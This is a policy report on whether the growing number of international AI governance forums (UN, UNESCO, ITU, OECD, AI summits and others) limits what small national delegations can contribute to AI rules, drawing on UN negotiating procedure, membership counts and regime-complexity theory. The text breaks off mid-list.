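# How the growing number of AI forums affects what small delegations can contribute to AI rules

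## What a small delegation is and how it takes part in writing rules

Governments discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several international forums at once: the UN General Assembly, the UN agencies UNESCO and ITU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies), a series of AI summits, and various regional or invitation-only groups. A forum here means a body or recurring meeting where governments discuss or adopt rules, principles or standards. Much of what these forums produce is soft law, meaning agreed principles, recommendations or declarations without legal force.

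Large foreign ministries can send someone to every AI forum. Many countries cannot, because they have only a few diplomats for all of international affairs. The number of forums may itself limit what these countries contribute to AI rules. Or they might contribute little anyway, because the forums that matter do not admit them, because they lack technical expertise, or because a country without a big market or an AI industry has little influence in any forum. If the number of forums is the problem, merging meetings or holding them one after another should help. If the problem is one of the others, those changes will make very little difference.

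In this report, a contribution is an act that can change an outcome: proposing an agenda item, drafting or amending text, or chairing. Attendance alone does not count, although most of these acts require it.

### Small states and small delegations

Scholars and governments define "small state" differently. A convenient definition at the UN is the one used by the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded in 1992. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) describes the Forum as 108 countries with populations near or under 10 million, more than half of the UN's 193 members. The Forum's members come from every region and every level of development (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Small States*). The population threshold is loose, since the guests announced for the Forum's fellowship programme included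 Zambia, Senegal and Burundi, which each have more than 10 million people (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations*).

A small delegation is a national team with too few people to attend all the meetings on a subject. The definition depends on the number of meetings, so it has no fixed headcount. Three diplomats may be plenty for one AI forum but far too few for five.

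Population is a poor guide to which countries have this problem. Lupel and colleagues recount that Switzerland, with about nine million people, made twenty submissions between 2003 and 2010 to the talks that produced the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources. Togo has a similar population but is much poorer. The Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating group of developing countries, includes some of the world's most populous states, yet its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) on a new UN forum for AI described many of its delegations as relatively small. Klock and Castro (2022), who study environmental negotiations, treat delegation size as a key indicator of inequality between formally equal states, and they look for its effects in "smaller and poorer countries". Pairing size with wealth is probably right, because a study that sorts countries by population alone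 will miss part of the effect.

### The permanent mission and the capital

A country's permanent mission, its standing office at a seat of international organisations such as New York or Geneva, does most of the daily work. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1975) lists the mission's functions, which include representing the state, negotiating, and finding out what the organisation is doing and reporting it home. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the General Assembly, missions in New York range from a single delegate to dozens. The convention also allows a state to accredit one person to two or more organisations, and an ambassador's letter of credentials in New York covers the UN and all its subsidiary organs. One diplomat can therefore formally represent a country in several organisations, but can attend only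 one meeting at a time.

A mission seldom settles a position without reporting to the capital and waiting for instructions, and on a technical subject the foreign ministry has to ask somebody else. The Swiss handbook gives the example of an invented resolution on chocolate, in which several delegations promise to return to a paragraph after checking with their health ministries. With AI, the question might go to a digital ministry, a data protection office or a justice ministry. Small states tend to have fewer specialists as well as fewer diplomats, as Lupel and colleagues note. Their missions in New York, Geneva and Paris may therefore all be waiting for an answer from the same official, in which case an extra diplomat in New York would not help much.

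At a course for small-state diplomats run by UNITAR, the UN's training institute, one participant complained less about a lack of money than about events being held at the same time, because there were too few representatives to attend them all and they had to choose. Participants also said that many missions could not process all the information they collected.

### How a text comes about

The General Assembly has the best-documented procedure. Other forums have their own rules, but a text generally passes through similar stages.

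The first step is to put the subject on the agenda, which any member state can do by writing to the Secretary-General with an explanatory memorandum and, if it likes, a draft resolution. One diplomat can write the letter, but winning other missions' support takes longer. Small states have used this procedure well. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, proposed an international criminal court in 1989, nearly a decade before governments adopted the court's statute. Under the UN General Assembly's *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), anyone who proposes a new mandate, meaning an instruction for the UN to do something, now has to supply a concept note with the rationale, the existing mandates on the subject, indicative costs and a timeline. Proponents may ask the UN Secretariat for help, which should matter most to missions that have no budget expert.

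The next step is the first draft, which is usually written by the sponsor, the state that starts the text. Sometimes the Assembly's president instead appoints ambassadors as facilitators to run the process, and their first version is called the zero draft. Drafting needs a specialist, or a diplomat with the time to become one. It gives the drafter a large advantage, because everyone else then has to argue for changes to existing text. The wording also often lasts. In the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025), a review of the organisation's mandates, the Secretary-General reported that since 2010 more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects had been very or extremely similar to earlier versions. A delegation that misses the first round may therefore have to live with the result for years. Other states can send written suggestions before the draft appears. This takes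 about the least effort of any contribution, since someone who knows the subject can do it in a few hours without being in the room.

Informal consultations follow. Diplomats distinguish "formal informals", which a facilitator convenes, sometimes with interpretation, from "informal informals", which a sponsor or facilitator can call and which have no interpretation or record. The UN publishes press releases and meeting records for its open formal meetings but nothing comparable for the small meetings where the wording changes, so a delegation that was absent cannot catch up by reading documents and has to ask a friendly colleague what happened.

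In line-by-line negotiation, delegations work from a compilation text, which shows each proposal in square brackets with the name of the country or group behind it. A paragraph moves from disputed to "agreed ad ref", meaning that negotiators accept it but still await final approval, and then to "agreed". This can take many rounds, and the proposer usually has to be present to defend, trade or reword a proposal. Texts have also grown longer, with resolutions of the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council averaging more than 3,000 words in 2024, nearly triple the figure thirty years earlier. Staff time matters most at this stage. A delegation needs one person who knows the file and attends throughout, and officials in its capital who answer between rounds.

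Adoption takes little work and gives most delegations little chance to change the text. A tentative deal often goes into a silence procedure, in which the text stands as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. When the General Assembly could not meet during the pandemic, Muhammad-Bande (2020), then its president, sent missions a Secretariat note that set the minimum deadline at 72 hours. That is plenty of time for a ministry with a UN desk, but an official who is also handling two other texts may not have read the draft by then. A state can still propose an amendment, ask for a vote or explain its position at adoption, and every member has one vote, but most of the wording is fixed by that stage.

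Follow-up is easy to overlook. Resolutions request reports, which inform the next debate, and that debate often leads to another resolution. In the 2026 talks on a declaration about sea level rise, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) fought for a paragraph on follow-up. Other delegations opposed it, citing the UN's efficiency drive as a reason to create no new mandates. Without such a paragraph, the subject can drop off the calendar, and someone has to get it back on the agenda.

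A chair or facilitator has influence over the text at nearly every stage, and small states often get the job. Lupel and colleagues suggest that others see them as less threatening. El Salvador and Estonia, for example, co-chair the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. Chairing takes up an ambassador's attention for months. For an event with a two-day programme, the co-chairs had to prepare and run preparatory meetings on 13 January, 8 April and 8 May 2026. A small mission that chairs one forum probably has little attention left for the others.

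### What small delegations ask for

One request from the small island states seems to fit this procedure closely, although it was not about AI. At a briefing on 12 February on the conclusions of the 2026 UN forum on financing for development, AOSIS (2026) said that its members' participation relied on "predictable timelines, reasonable pacing and text-based negotiations from the outset". Predictable timelines allow a mission to assign its one economist and warn the capital. Reasonable pacing gives the capital time to reply between rounds. Negotiating on a text from the start spares a delegation the opening weeks of general discussion, when there is nothing to amend, and lets people who cannot attend comment in writing. AOSIS planned to comment this way by sending input for the zero draft through the G77.

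This does not mean that AOSIS wants fewer meetings. One day earlier, in talks on reforming another part of the UN, it opposed a possible merger of the session reserved for small islands with the sessions for African, least developed, landlocked and middle-income countries. It complained that the time for small islands had already shrunk. A merged meeting takes less staff time to attend, but it can leave a small group of countries with a few minutes in a crowded programme.

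### From more forums to fewer contributions

This report examines the claim that when more forums cover the same subject, a small delegation contributes less to the rules. The same number of people would have more meetings, drafts and deadlines to handle, so they would cover each forum less thoroughly. They would make fewer contributions, especially in the informal and line-by-line stages, which require someone in the room, and other countries would then write the rules.

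There is some evidence that a growing number of forums makes participation harder for small delegations. The Secretary-General's mandate review counted 27,000 UN meetings in 2024 and more than 240 bodies that needed Secretariat support in 2025. It found that having to consult many separate UN offices raises costs "particularly for smaller delegations". But growth inside the UN has been modest: meetings were still below their 2019 peak, and the number of bodies had risen by only eight in a decade. If the number of forums is a problem for AI in particular, the cause is more likely to be the forums created for this one subject, inside and outside the UN. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) says that small states prefer multilateral organisations partly because these lower the cost of diplomacy. A single meeting can bring everyone together, and each further forum on the same subject reduces that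 saving.

There is mostly concern, and little evidence, about whether small delegations influence the final rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) warns that countries of the Global South may end up adopting systems and standards they had little power to shape. Its average scores, 27 for the Global South and 55 for the Global North, measure what governments have done at home about responsible AI, not who wrote the international texts.

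A country that misses some forums can still influence the rules. It may concentrate on a single forum and do well there, or let a negotiating group speak for it. However, *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, a Commonwealth study of small states in trade talks, reports that the members with the most technical capacity find it relatively easy to dominate such groups. An absent government may also have been content with the text.

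Three explanations could account for a small delegation's silence, and one is that it is not a member of the forum. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), involvement in the restricted AI forums varied with countries' economic status and interest in the subject, while universal membership in the UN's core bodies did not appear to limit participation. But the second finding concerns only who is allowed to take part. A mission with one delegate still cannot attend an open meeting while that delegate is in another.

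A lack of technical expertise can also hold small delegations back. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how unequal education, research capacity and infrastructure limit many countries' role in developing AI. But expertise can give a small country leverage in negotiations. Estonia, for example, with well under two million people, used its reputation in cybersecurity to bring the subject formally before the Security Council in 2021.

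The last rival explanation is that small countries lack market power. A government that hosts the leading AI companies, or whose consumers those companies need, can impose conditions regardless of what the forums agree. A small country can attend every session, propose good amendments and still not get its way, because nobody needs its consent.

Each of these explanations implies a different pattern. If exclusion is the cause, small delegations should be active in the universal forums and missing only from the closed ones. If they lack expertise, they should attend and speak on principles but say little about the technical paragraphs, and lending them a specialist should help even when the calendar stays crowded. If they lack market power, they should make proposals that don't reach the final text. If the number of forums is the cause, the same country with the same staff should contribute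 less when meetings clash and more again when organisers spread them out. Comparing a country with itself over several years is therefore more informative than comparing Switzerland with Togo, which differ in many other ways.

Even with good records, some of these causes will be hard to separate. When meetings clash, a country with a single AI specialist can send that person to only one of them, so a scheduling problem can look like a lack of expertise. Powerful states may also create new forums because the existing ones do not give them what they want, in which case the growing number of forums is partly a result of market power. Separating these causes takes evidence of who proposed which words and which of those words stayed in the text, and attendance lists do not provide it.

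## The forums where AI rules are discussed, and who belongs to them

A small delegation's problem depends partly on which forums its country may enter, because only those forums can overload it. Estonia and Tuvalu, for example, both belong to the UN, UNESCO and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Estonia also belongs to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the EU, all of which work on AI, while Tuvalu belongs to none of those four.

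The table lists the main forums in late 2026. Those from the top row through the ISO/IEC committee are open to all countries in principle, except the Scientific Panel, which consists of individual experts. The forums below the committee restrict who may take part, at least while they write the text.

| Forum | Members | Last main output | Legally binding? | Who drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Global Digital Compact (2024); resolution 79/325 on the Dialogue and Panel (2025) | No | Member states, led by two ambassadors |
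| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | All 193 UN members | First session (July 2026) | No | Two co-chairs, who write a summary |
| Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | 40 experts | Preliminary report (July 2026) | No | The experts |
| UNESCO | 194 countries | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | No | Experts, then member states |
| ITU | 194 countries, plus companies and universities | Technical standards; AI for Good summit (July 2026) | No | Study groups of officials and engineers |
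| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | A growing series of technical standards | No | Experts from the national bodies |
| OECD AI principles | 38 OECD members; ten other countries had adhered by June 2025 | Revised principles (May 2024) | No | A committee of OECD members |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU | Council meeting (February 2026) | No | A steering group, for approval by all members |
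| AI summits | Whoever the host invites; 90 countries endorsed the last text | New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | No | The host government |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories in June 2026 | The convention (2024) | Yes, for those that ratify, once it is in force | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Leaders' declarations (June 2026) | No | Members, led by that year's host |
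| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | AI principles (2019) | No | Members, drawing on the OECD text |
| Summits on military AI (REAIM) | Whoever the hosts invite | Blueprint for Action (2024), before a third summit in Spain | No | The host governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Founding agreement (July 2026) | The agreement creates a body and sets no rules for AI | China proposed the body |

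In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the international response to AI fragmented and unevenly representative. Nearly all of it is soft law, and the Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table that sets rules for AI itself.

### The General Assembly track

In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024, governments committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. They then took eleven months to agree on how the two would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Costa Rica has about five million people, so a small state helped design the newest UN forum on AI.

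The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly set these terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted by consensus on 26 August. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General's expert advisers on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had proposed two meetings a year. Governments use the sessions to discuss cooperation and compare experience on subjects such as safe AI systems, shortages of skills and computing power, human rights, and the compatibility of national rules. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part.

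The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary in their own name. A small delegation therefore does not have to negotiate line by line, but it also has no text to amend. Unless it is co-chairing, it can only try to persuade the co-chairs, by speaking or writing to them.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives the dates of the second session as 3–4 May 2027, in New York. Governments will negotiate in consultations that the session's co-chairs must hold to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, expects the review between October 2027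 and August 2028. Oweke thinks governments could give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, begin work on a treaty, or close down both the Dialogue and the Panel. A mission that can spare someone for only part of this process should probably send them to the consultations rather than to the annual session.

The Panel takes up much less of a delegation's time. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any one country. At least 153 UN members therefore have no national on the Panel. Its yearly report may inform policy but must not prescribe it, and its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. The report gives governments with no AI specialists a free summary of the science, which could make up for some of the expertise they lack.

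### UN agencies and technical standards

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has more member states behind it than any other text in the table. Experts selected by UNESCO wrote the first draft, which governments then negotiated. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Latin American and Caribbean governments later included all ten of its principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration. The negotiations ended five years ago, so the Recommendation now creates work mainly for the officials who apply it at home. Counting forums overstates the burden on diplomats if some have finished drafting.

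The ITU holds the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva and also writes technical standards. In July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Global Commission. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that the commission has roughly 44 members. These include heads of state or government from Estonia, Iceland, Namibia, Singapore and Togo, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Small states are well represented, but only those chosen have a seat, even though the ITU itself has open membership.

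ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI whose members are national standards bodies. ISO, the IEC, the ITU and the IEEE, an engineers' association, together had 3 AI standards in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. Diplomats rarely work on them, so the work falls to a standards office and to engineers whose employers can spare them. A country without such engineers gains little from its right to take part. A lack of expertise probably prevents more small states from contributing to AI standards than a lack of time does.

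UN agencies also deal with different ministries. UNESCO works with those for education, science and culture, the ITU with telecommunications, and the International Labour Organization with labour. The Advisory Body saw this specialisation as one reason why no agency deals with AI as a whole. It could help a small government by spreading the work beyond the foreign ministry, but it could also mean that nobody knows what the country has said elsewhere. There are also many documents to track. The Advisory Body's selection from UN and related organisations included 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding, and 27 broader instruments that might apply to it, 23 of them binding.

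### Members, guests and late signatories

In most of the other forums, a small state can sign a text more easily than it can help write one. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD's AI principles. A committee of members turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. Any country may adhere, but one that adheres late accepts wording that others chose. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, becoming one of ten non-members to have done so, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

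To join the Global Partnership on AI, which merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, a country must adhere to the OECD principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page. All existing members must also agree. About twenty of the 46 member countries are small states, but nearly all of these are wealthy and most are European. No Caribbean or Pacific island state is a member, and Senegal is the only African member. The fee is modest by diplomatic standards, but the requirement to nominate experts is probably harder to meet and can exclude countries that lack expertise.

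The G7 and G20 have fixed memberships. For its 2026 summit in Évian, the French government invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partners, none of them a small state. African countries have an indirect voice in the G20 through the African Union.

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and no permanent secretariat carries the work from one summit to the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the series in two. A core group would discuss the most advanced AI systems, choose the hosts and set the agenda. It would select its members by criteria such as national AI capabilities, expert talent or regulation. The host or the core group would select a wider group to discuss AI in the public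 interest. Singapore might qualify for the core group, but most small states would not.

New Delhi was the fourth summit and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture as endorsers of the summit's declaration. Around forty of the countries are small states, but Fiji is the only Pacific island state among them. The declaration creates no obligations, and most of its paragraphs only take note of voluntary initiatives. EU governments could see the wording in advance, because the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a revised draft while the list of endorsers was still blank. Switzerland, also a small state, will host the 2027 summit and will presumably have the same freedom to choose the guests and set the agenda.

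Countries outside Europe helped to write the Council of Europe's convention. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the organisation's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-members. Costa Rica and Uruguay, both small states, were among the 11. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein among them. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it in May 2026. Once the treaty is in force, any country can apply to join, again on terms that it did not negotiate.

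Two newer groups reflect the rivalry between China and the United States. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, when Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined. A small state can evidently enter such a group if it has something the leading country wants. The State Department's first planned project under the partnership's fund, a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starts with a pilot at Panama's ports.

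Governments discuss military uses of AI separately because resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue and the Panel to non-military matters. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in 2024. Governments also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which any state can join. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites research on how hard it is for negotiators there to agree. A small state that cares about both civilian and military AI has to follow two sets of talks.

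### The count of 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the Advisory Body's 2024 report. Its staff took seven AI initiatives outside the UN and checked which countries were party to each:

- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
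- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 44 of these to only one or two. The remaining 118 were party to none.

The choice of initiatives partly determines the result. One of the seven belongs to the G7, so no country outside the G7 could be party to all of them. The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's Recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. Including them would have put almost every country on the list at least once. Regional bodies do not appear either, and belonging to the EU or the African Union did not count as involvement. This matters most for Africa, where 48 of 54 countries were party to none of the seven initiatives,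 yet 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025.

The Advisory Body counted countries as party to an initiative if they had endorsed its final text, except for the Council of Europe convention, where it counted those that took part in drafting. The count therefore gives little information about which countries shaped the wording. The Advisory Body noted that several initiatives accept later adherents, but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough.

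Of New Delhi's endorsers, 29 had not joined any of the seven earlier initiatives. Nearly half of these are small states, such as Bhutan, Botswana, Fiji, Guyana and the Maldives. If New Delhi counts as an eighth initiative, 89 countries are still party to none.

| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven (2024) | Party to none, with New Delhi added (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
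| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 18 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 30 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 40 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 89 |

The new Shanghai organisation lowers the number further, since at least Laos and Pakistan were among the 89. Millennium Post's *AI for All* reports that about 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit, but that figure is unrelated to the Advisory Body's 118.

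This progress is limited. Endorsing one voluntary declaration does not give a country the right to attend the next summit, and it does not show whether the country proposed or changed any of the text. Most of Africa and more than half of Latin America and the Caribbean remain outside every initiative in this extended count.

### Which small states the forums can overload

Countries that took no part in the seven initiatives spent no negotiators' time on them, so those initiatives cannot have overloaded them directly. Their diplomats are busy with whatever their own region organises and with the forums open to everyone: the General Assembly's resolutions and consultations, the Global Dialogue, UNESCO, the ITU and the talks on autonomous weapons. A single page of the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists regional AI initiatives by the League of Arab States, the Organisation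 of Islamic Cooperation, the Organisation of Turkic States, the South American bloc Mercosur and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, among others. Closed forums can still create some work for outsiders, who may have to study a finished text before deciding whether to adhere to it.

Among small states, those with good connections take part in the most forums. Costa Rica is in the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and joined Pax Silica, in addition to its UN work. Estonia has a similar load. If the number of forums limits what small delegations contribute, the effect should be clearest in countries like these, while exclusion should matter more for countries like Tuvalu. But well-connected small states tend to be richer and to have more specialists, so they may cope with many forums better than a poorer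 country copes with three.

### Rules made outside any forum

Some of the rules with the greatest practical effect are made outside these forums. EU member governments and the European Parliament write the EU's AI Act, which binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. Small EU members such as Malta and Luxembourg have a vote on it, but small states outside the EU do not. The Act still affects them, partly through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other countries. Non-members also had no vote in 2026, when the EU amended the Act and postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

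The United States uses export controls to decide who can buy advanced AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can affect any country that hosts such a data centre, but only the US government decides its terms. This fits the general approach of the Trump administration, which, according to CSIS, rejects global governance of AI and wants American standards to spread through exports of American technology.

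The US government has also made arrangements directly with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could affect AI products used worldwide, but other governments are not part of the arrangement and have no draft to comment on.

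## Theory: why many forums could weaken small states or help them

Lawyers and political scientists were arguing about the growing number of international forums long before governments began to discuss AI. They call a subject fragmented when several bodies make rules on it and none is in charge. They call the overlapping bodies and agreements on such a subject a regime complex. AI has a regime complex because several forums have adopted texts on it and none can overrule the others.

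Scholars disagree about who gains from having many forums. Some think powerful states do, because they have the staff and influence to work in every forum. Others think weaker states can gain as well, because a state that keeps losing in one forum can try another. Most of this work is about "weaker" or "developing" states, so it only partly applies to small delegations.

### Why powerful states may prefer many narrow forums

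Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that powerful states promote fragmentation because it preserves their dominance. Practising lawyers had worried mainly that a growing number of international courts would contradict one another, while many academics thought that competition among institutions was harmless or even healthy. Benvenisti and Downs thought that both groups had underestimated the problem. They describe four strategies by which powerful states, particularly the United States, keep the system fragmented:

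1. They sign many narrow agreements, each with one function, and avoid broad ones.
2. They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings.
3. They avoid creating secretariats or courts that can make policy independently, and limit the authority of those they cannot avoid.
4. They create a new forum, or move to another existing one, when the old forum becomes too responsive to weaker states.

Narrow agreements hurt weaker states by making it harder for them to form coalitions. Weaker states are numerous and differ widely in their economies, institutions and geography, so they seldom all want the same thing on a given subject. Weak groups in a national legislature get round this problem by trading votes across subjects, but that works only where the same people decide on many subjects, as they do in few international bodies. Suppose an island state cares most about climate finance and a landlocked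 state about access to its neighbours' ports. They can back each other on these issues in the General Assembly, but they can't make that trade in a forum that deals only with AI.

One-off meetings make such bargains even harder, since a state that does another a favour has no later meeting at which to ask for one in return. A powerful state that can easily move to another forum may win concessions just by threatening to leave, while the same threat from a small state such as Tuvalu would have very little effect.

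According to Benvenisti and Downs, fragmentation gives weaker states fewer chances to build coalitions across subjects and makes it much harder for international legal bodies to fit the scattered rules back together. They also argue that powerful states do not have to answer for the failings of a patchwork of institutions, because it looks like an accident.

Benvenisti and Downs are less convincing on whether powerful states intend these effects than on the effects themselves. They accept that the institutions the Allied powers built around the Second World War were narrow largely by accident, because each dealt with a separate problem as it arose. They add that the great powers then did nothing to help the UN coordinate its specialised agencies through its Economic and Social Council, as the UN Charter required. But governments also have other reasons to create forums. In *The Rise of International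 Regime Complexity*, a review of fifteen years of research, Alter and Raustiala (2018) note that adding an institution can be easier than reforming one, that rising powers want bodies in which they have more influence, and that groups without a voice set up their own forums. The motive makes little difference to a small delegation, because a new forum takes the same staff time whoever started it.

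The AI forums partly fit Benvenisti and Downs's argument. The AI summits, which have no permanent secretariat, and the UN's Global Dialogue, which holds one short session a year, both come close to what they describe. But the General Assembly, where small states are a majority, agreed to the Dialogue's terms by consensus, so it is hard to attribute those terms to a few powerful states alone. Powerful states may still have insisted on a weak Dialogue as a condition of having one at all.

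Trade offers a clearer case of deliberate choice. Benvenisti (2016), in *Democracy Captured*, saw a "divide and conquer" strategy in talks on transatlantic and trans-Pacific trade agreements. Negotiators chose small groups of countries and kept the proposed rules secret, which shut out many of the people and countries the rules would affect.

### Why complexity rewards states with more experts

Drezner (2009), in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, begins by explaining why international institutions can restrain powerful states. An institution gives governments a focal point, an obvious rule or forum that they all expect one another to use. When everyone knows which rule applies, violations are easy to see, and even a great power loses some reputation by breaking it. Weaker states can then rely on the rule instead of their own strength.

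Drezner gives three reasons why this effect fades as institutions multiply. Focal points work because they are rare, and each new body adds another. Conflicting mandates weaken every government's sense of legal obligation. Complying with more rules also costs more. Great powers fare better in all three respects. They have more ways to persuade others which rule applies, and when two governments bring conflicting precedents to a negotiation, the one with more power to enforce its version has the advantage.

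Drezner's argument about staff applies most directly to small delegations. Governments need lawyers and technical experts to deal with many bodies and treaties. Large bureaucracies can easily provide these people, but they are scarce in much of the developing world. Some governments hire Western law firms, which solves the shortage but strains their budgets. NGOs can supply some expertise, though Drezner considers them an imperfect substitute. Governments without experts therefore have to decide on partial information, while better-staffed ones can work out how a move in one forum will affect another.

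The two arguments imply different remedies. If the main problem is expertise, lending a small mission two good lawyers should help a lot. But it would help much less with the obstacle to coalitions that Benvenisti and Downs describe, because a well-staffed delegation in a single-subject forum still has nothing to trade. Broader forums, or formal links between narrow ones, would address that better.

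Alter and Raustiala agree that richer states can more easily send several delegations to several meetings. But they also ask whether complexity really changes who benefits, since powerful states have long dominated world politics. Drezner does not claim that every regime complex favours great powers equally. The effect may depend largely on how easily a powerful state or an interest group can capture the individual bodies.

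### How weaker states can use several forums

A weak state with only one forum has to accept what that forum decides. If there are several, it has two other options. In forum shopping, a state chooses the existing forum most likely to give it the result it wants. In forum shifting, sometimes called regime shifting, a state moves a subject from one forum to another to change the result, often to reshape the wider system of rules. Great powers do both. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, is the main source for the idea that weaker states can do it too.

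Alter and Meunier (2009), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, summarise Helfer's strategy. Governments that have lost in one forum take the subject to another whose priorities are closer to theirs, as developing countries did when they raised their objections to the World Trade Organization's patent rules at the World Health Organization. In the new forum, the governments obtain statements or rules that reflect their concerns. They then go back to the original forum, cite those texts and try to have exceptions written into the main rules. If they do not go back, weaker states may be left with a favourable text that stronger states ignore.

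The strategy depends on forums having different politics. Different membership is one reason they do, but Alter and Raustiala point out that two institutions with identical members can still reach different decisions if economists staff one and the other works closely with environmental groups. A small state worried about AI surveillance might therefore do better in a human rights body than in a telecommunications agency, even if the same governments belong to both.

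A state can also use what scholars call strategic inconsistency. The state helps create a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another, which gives it some freedom to choose which to follow. A small government could find this useful when a powerful partner presses it to apply a rule it dislikes.

Alter and Meunier conclude that the effects of complexity "do not point in a single direction". Their essay introduces case studies from trade, security, refugee policy and other fields, in which complexity sometimes favoured powerful states and sometimes helped weaker actors. Several of the mechanisms they describe could work either way for a small delegation:

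- **Outside advice.** No government can keep track of every institution, so experts, lawyers and NGOs gain influence. They can make up for a country's lack of specialists, but rich governments can hire the best ones.
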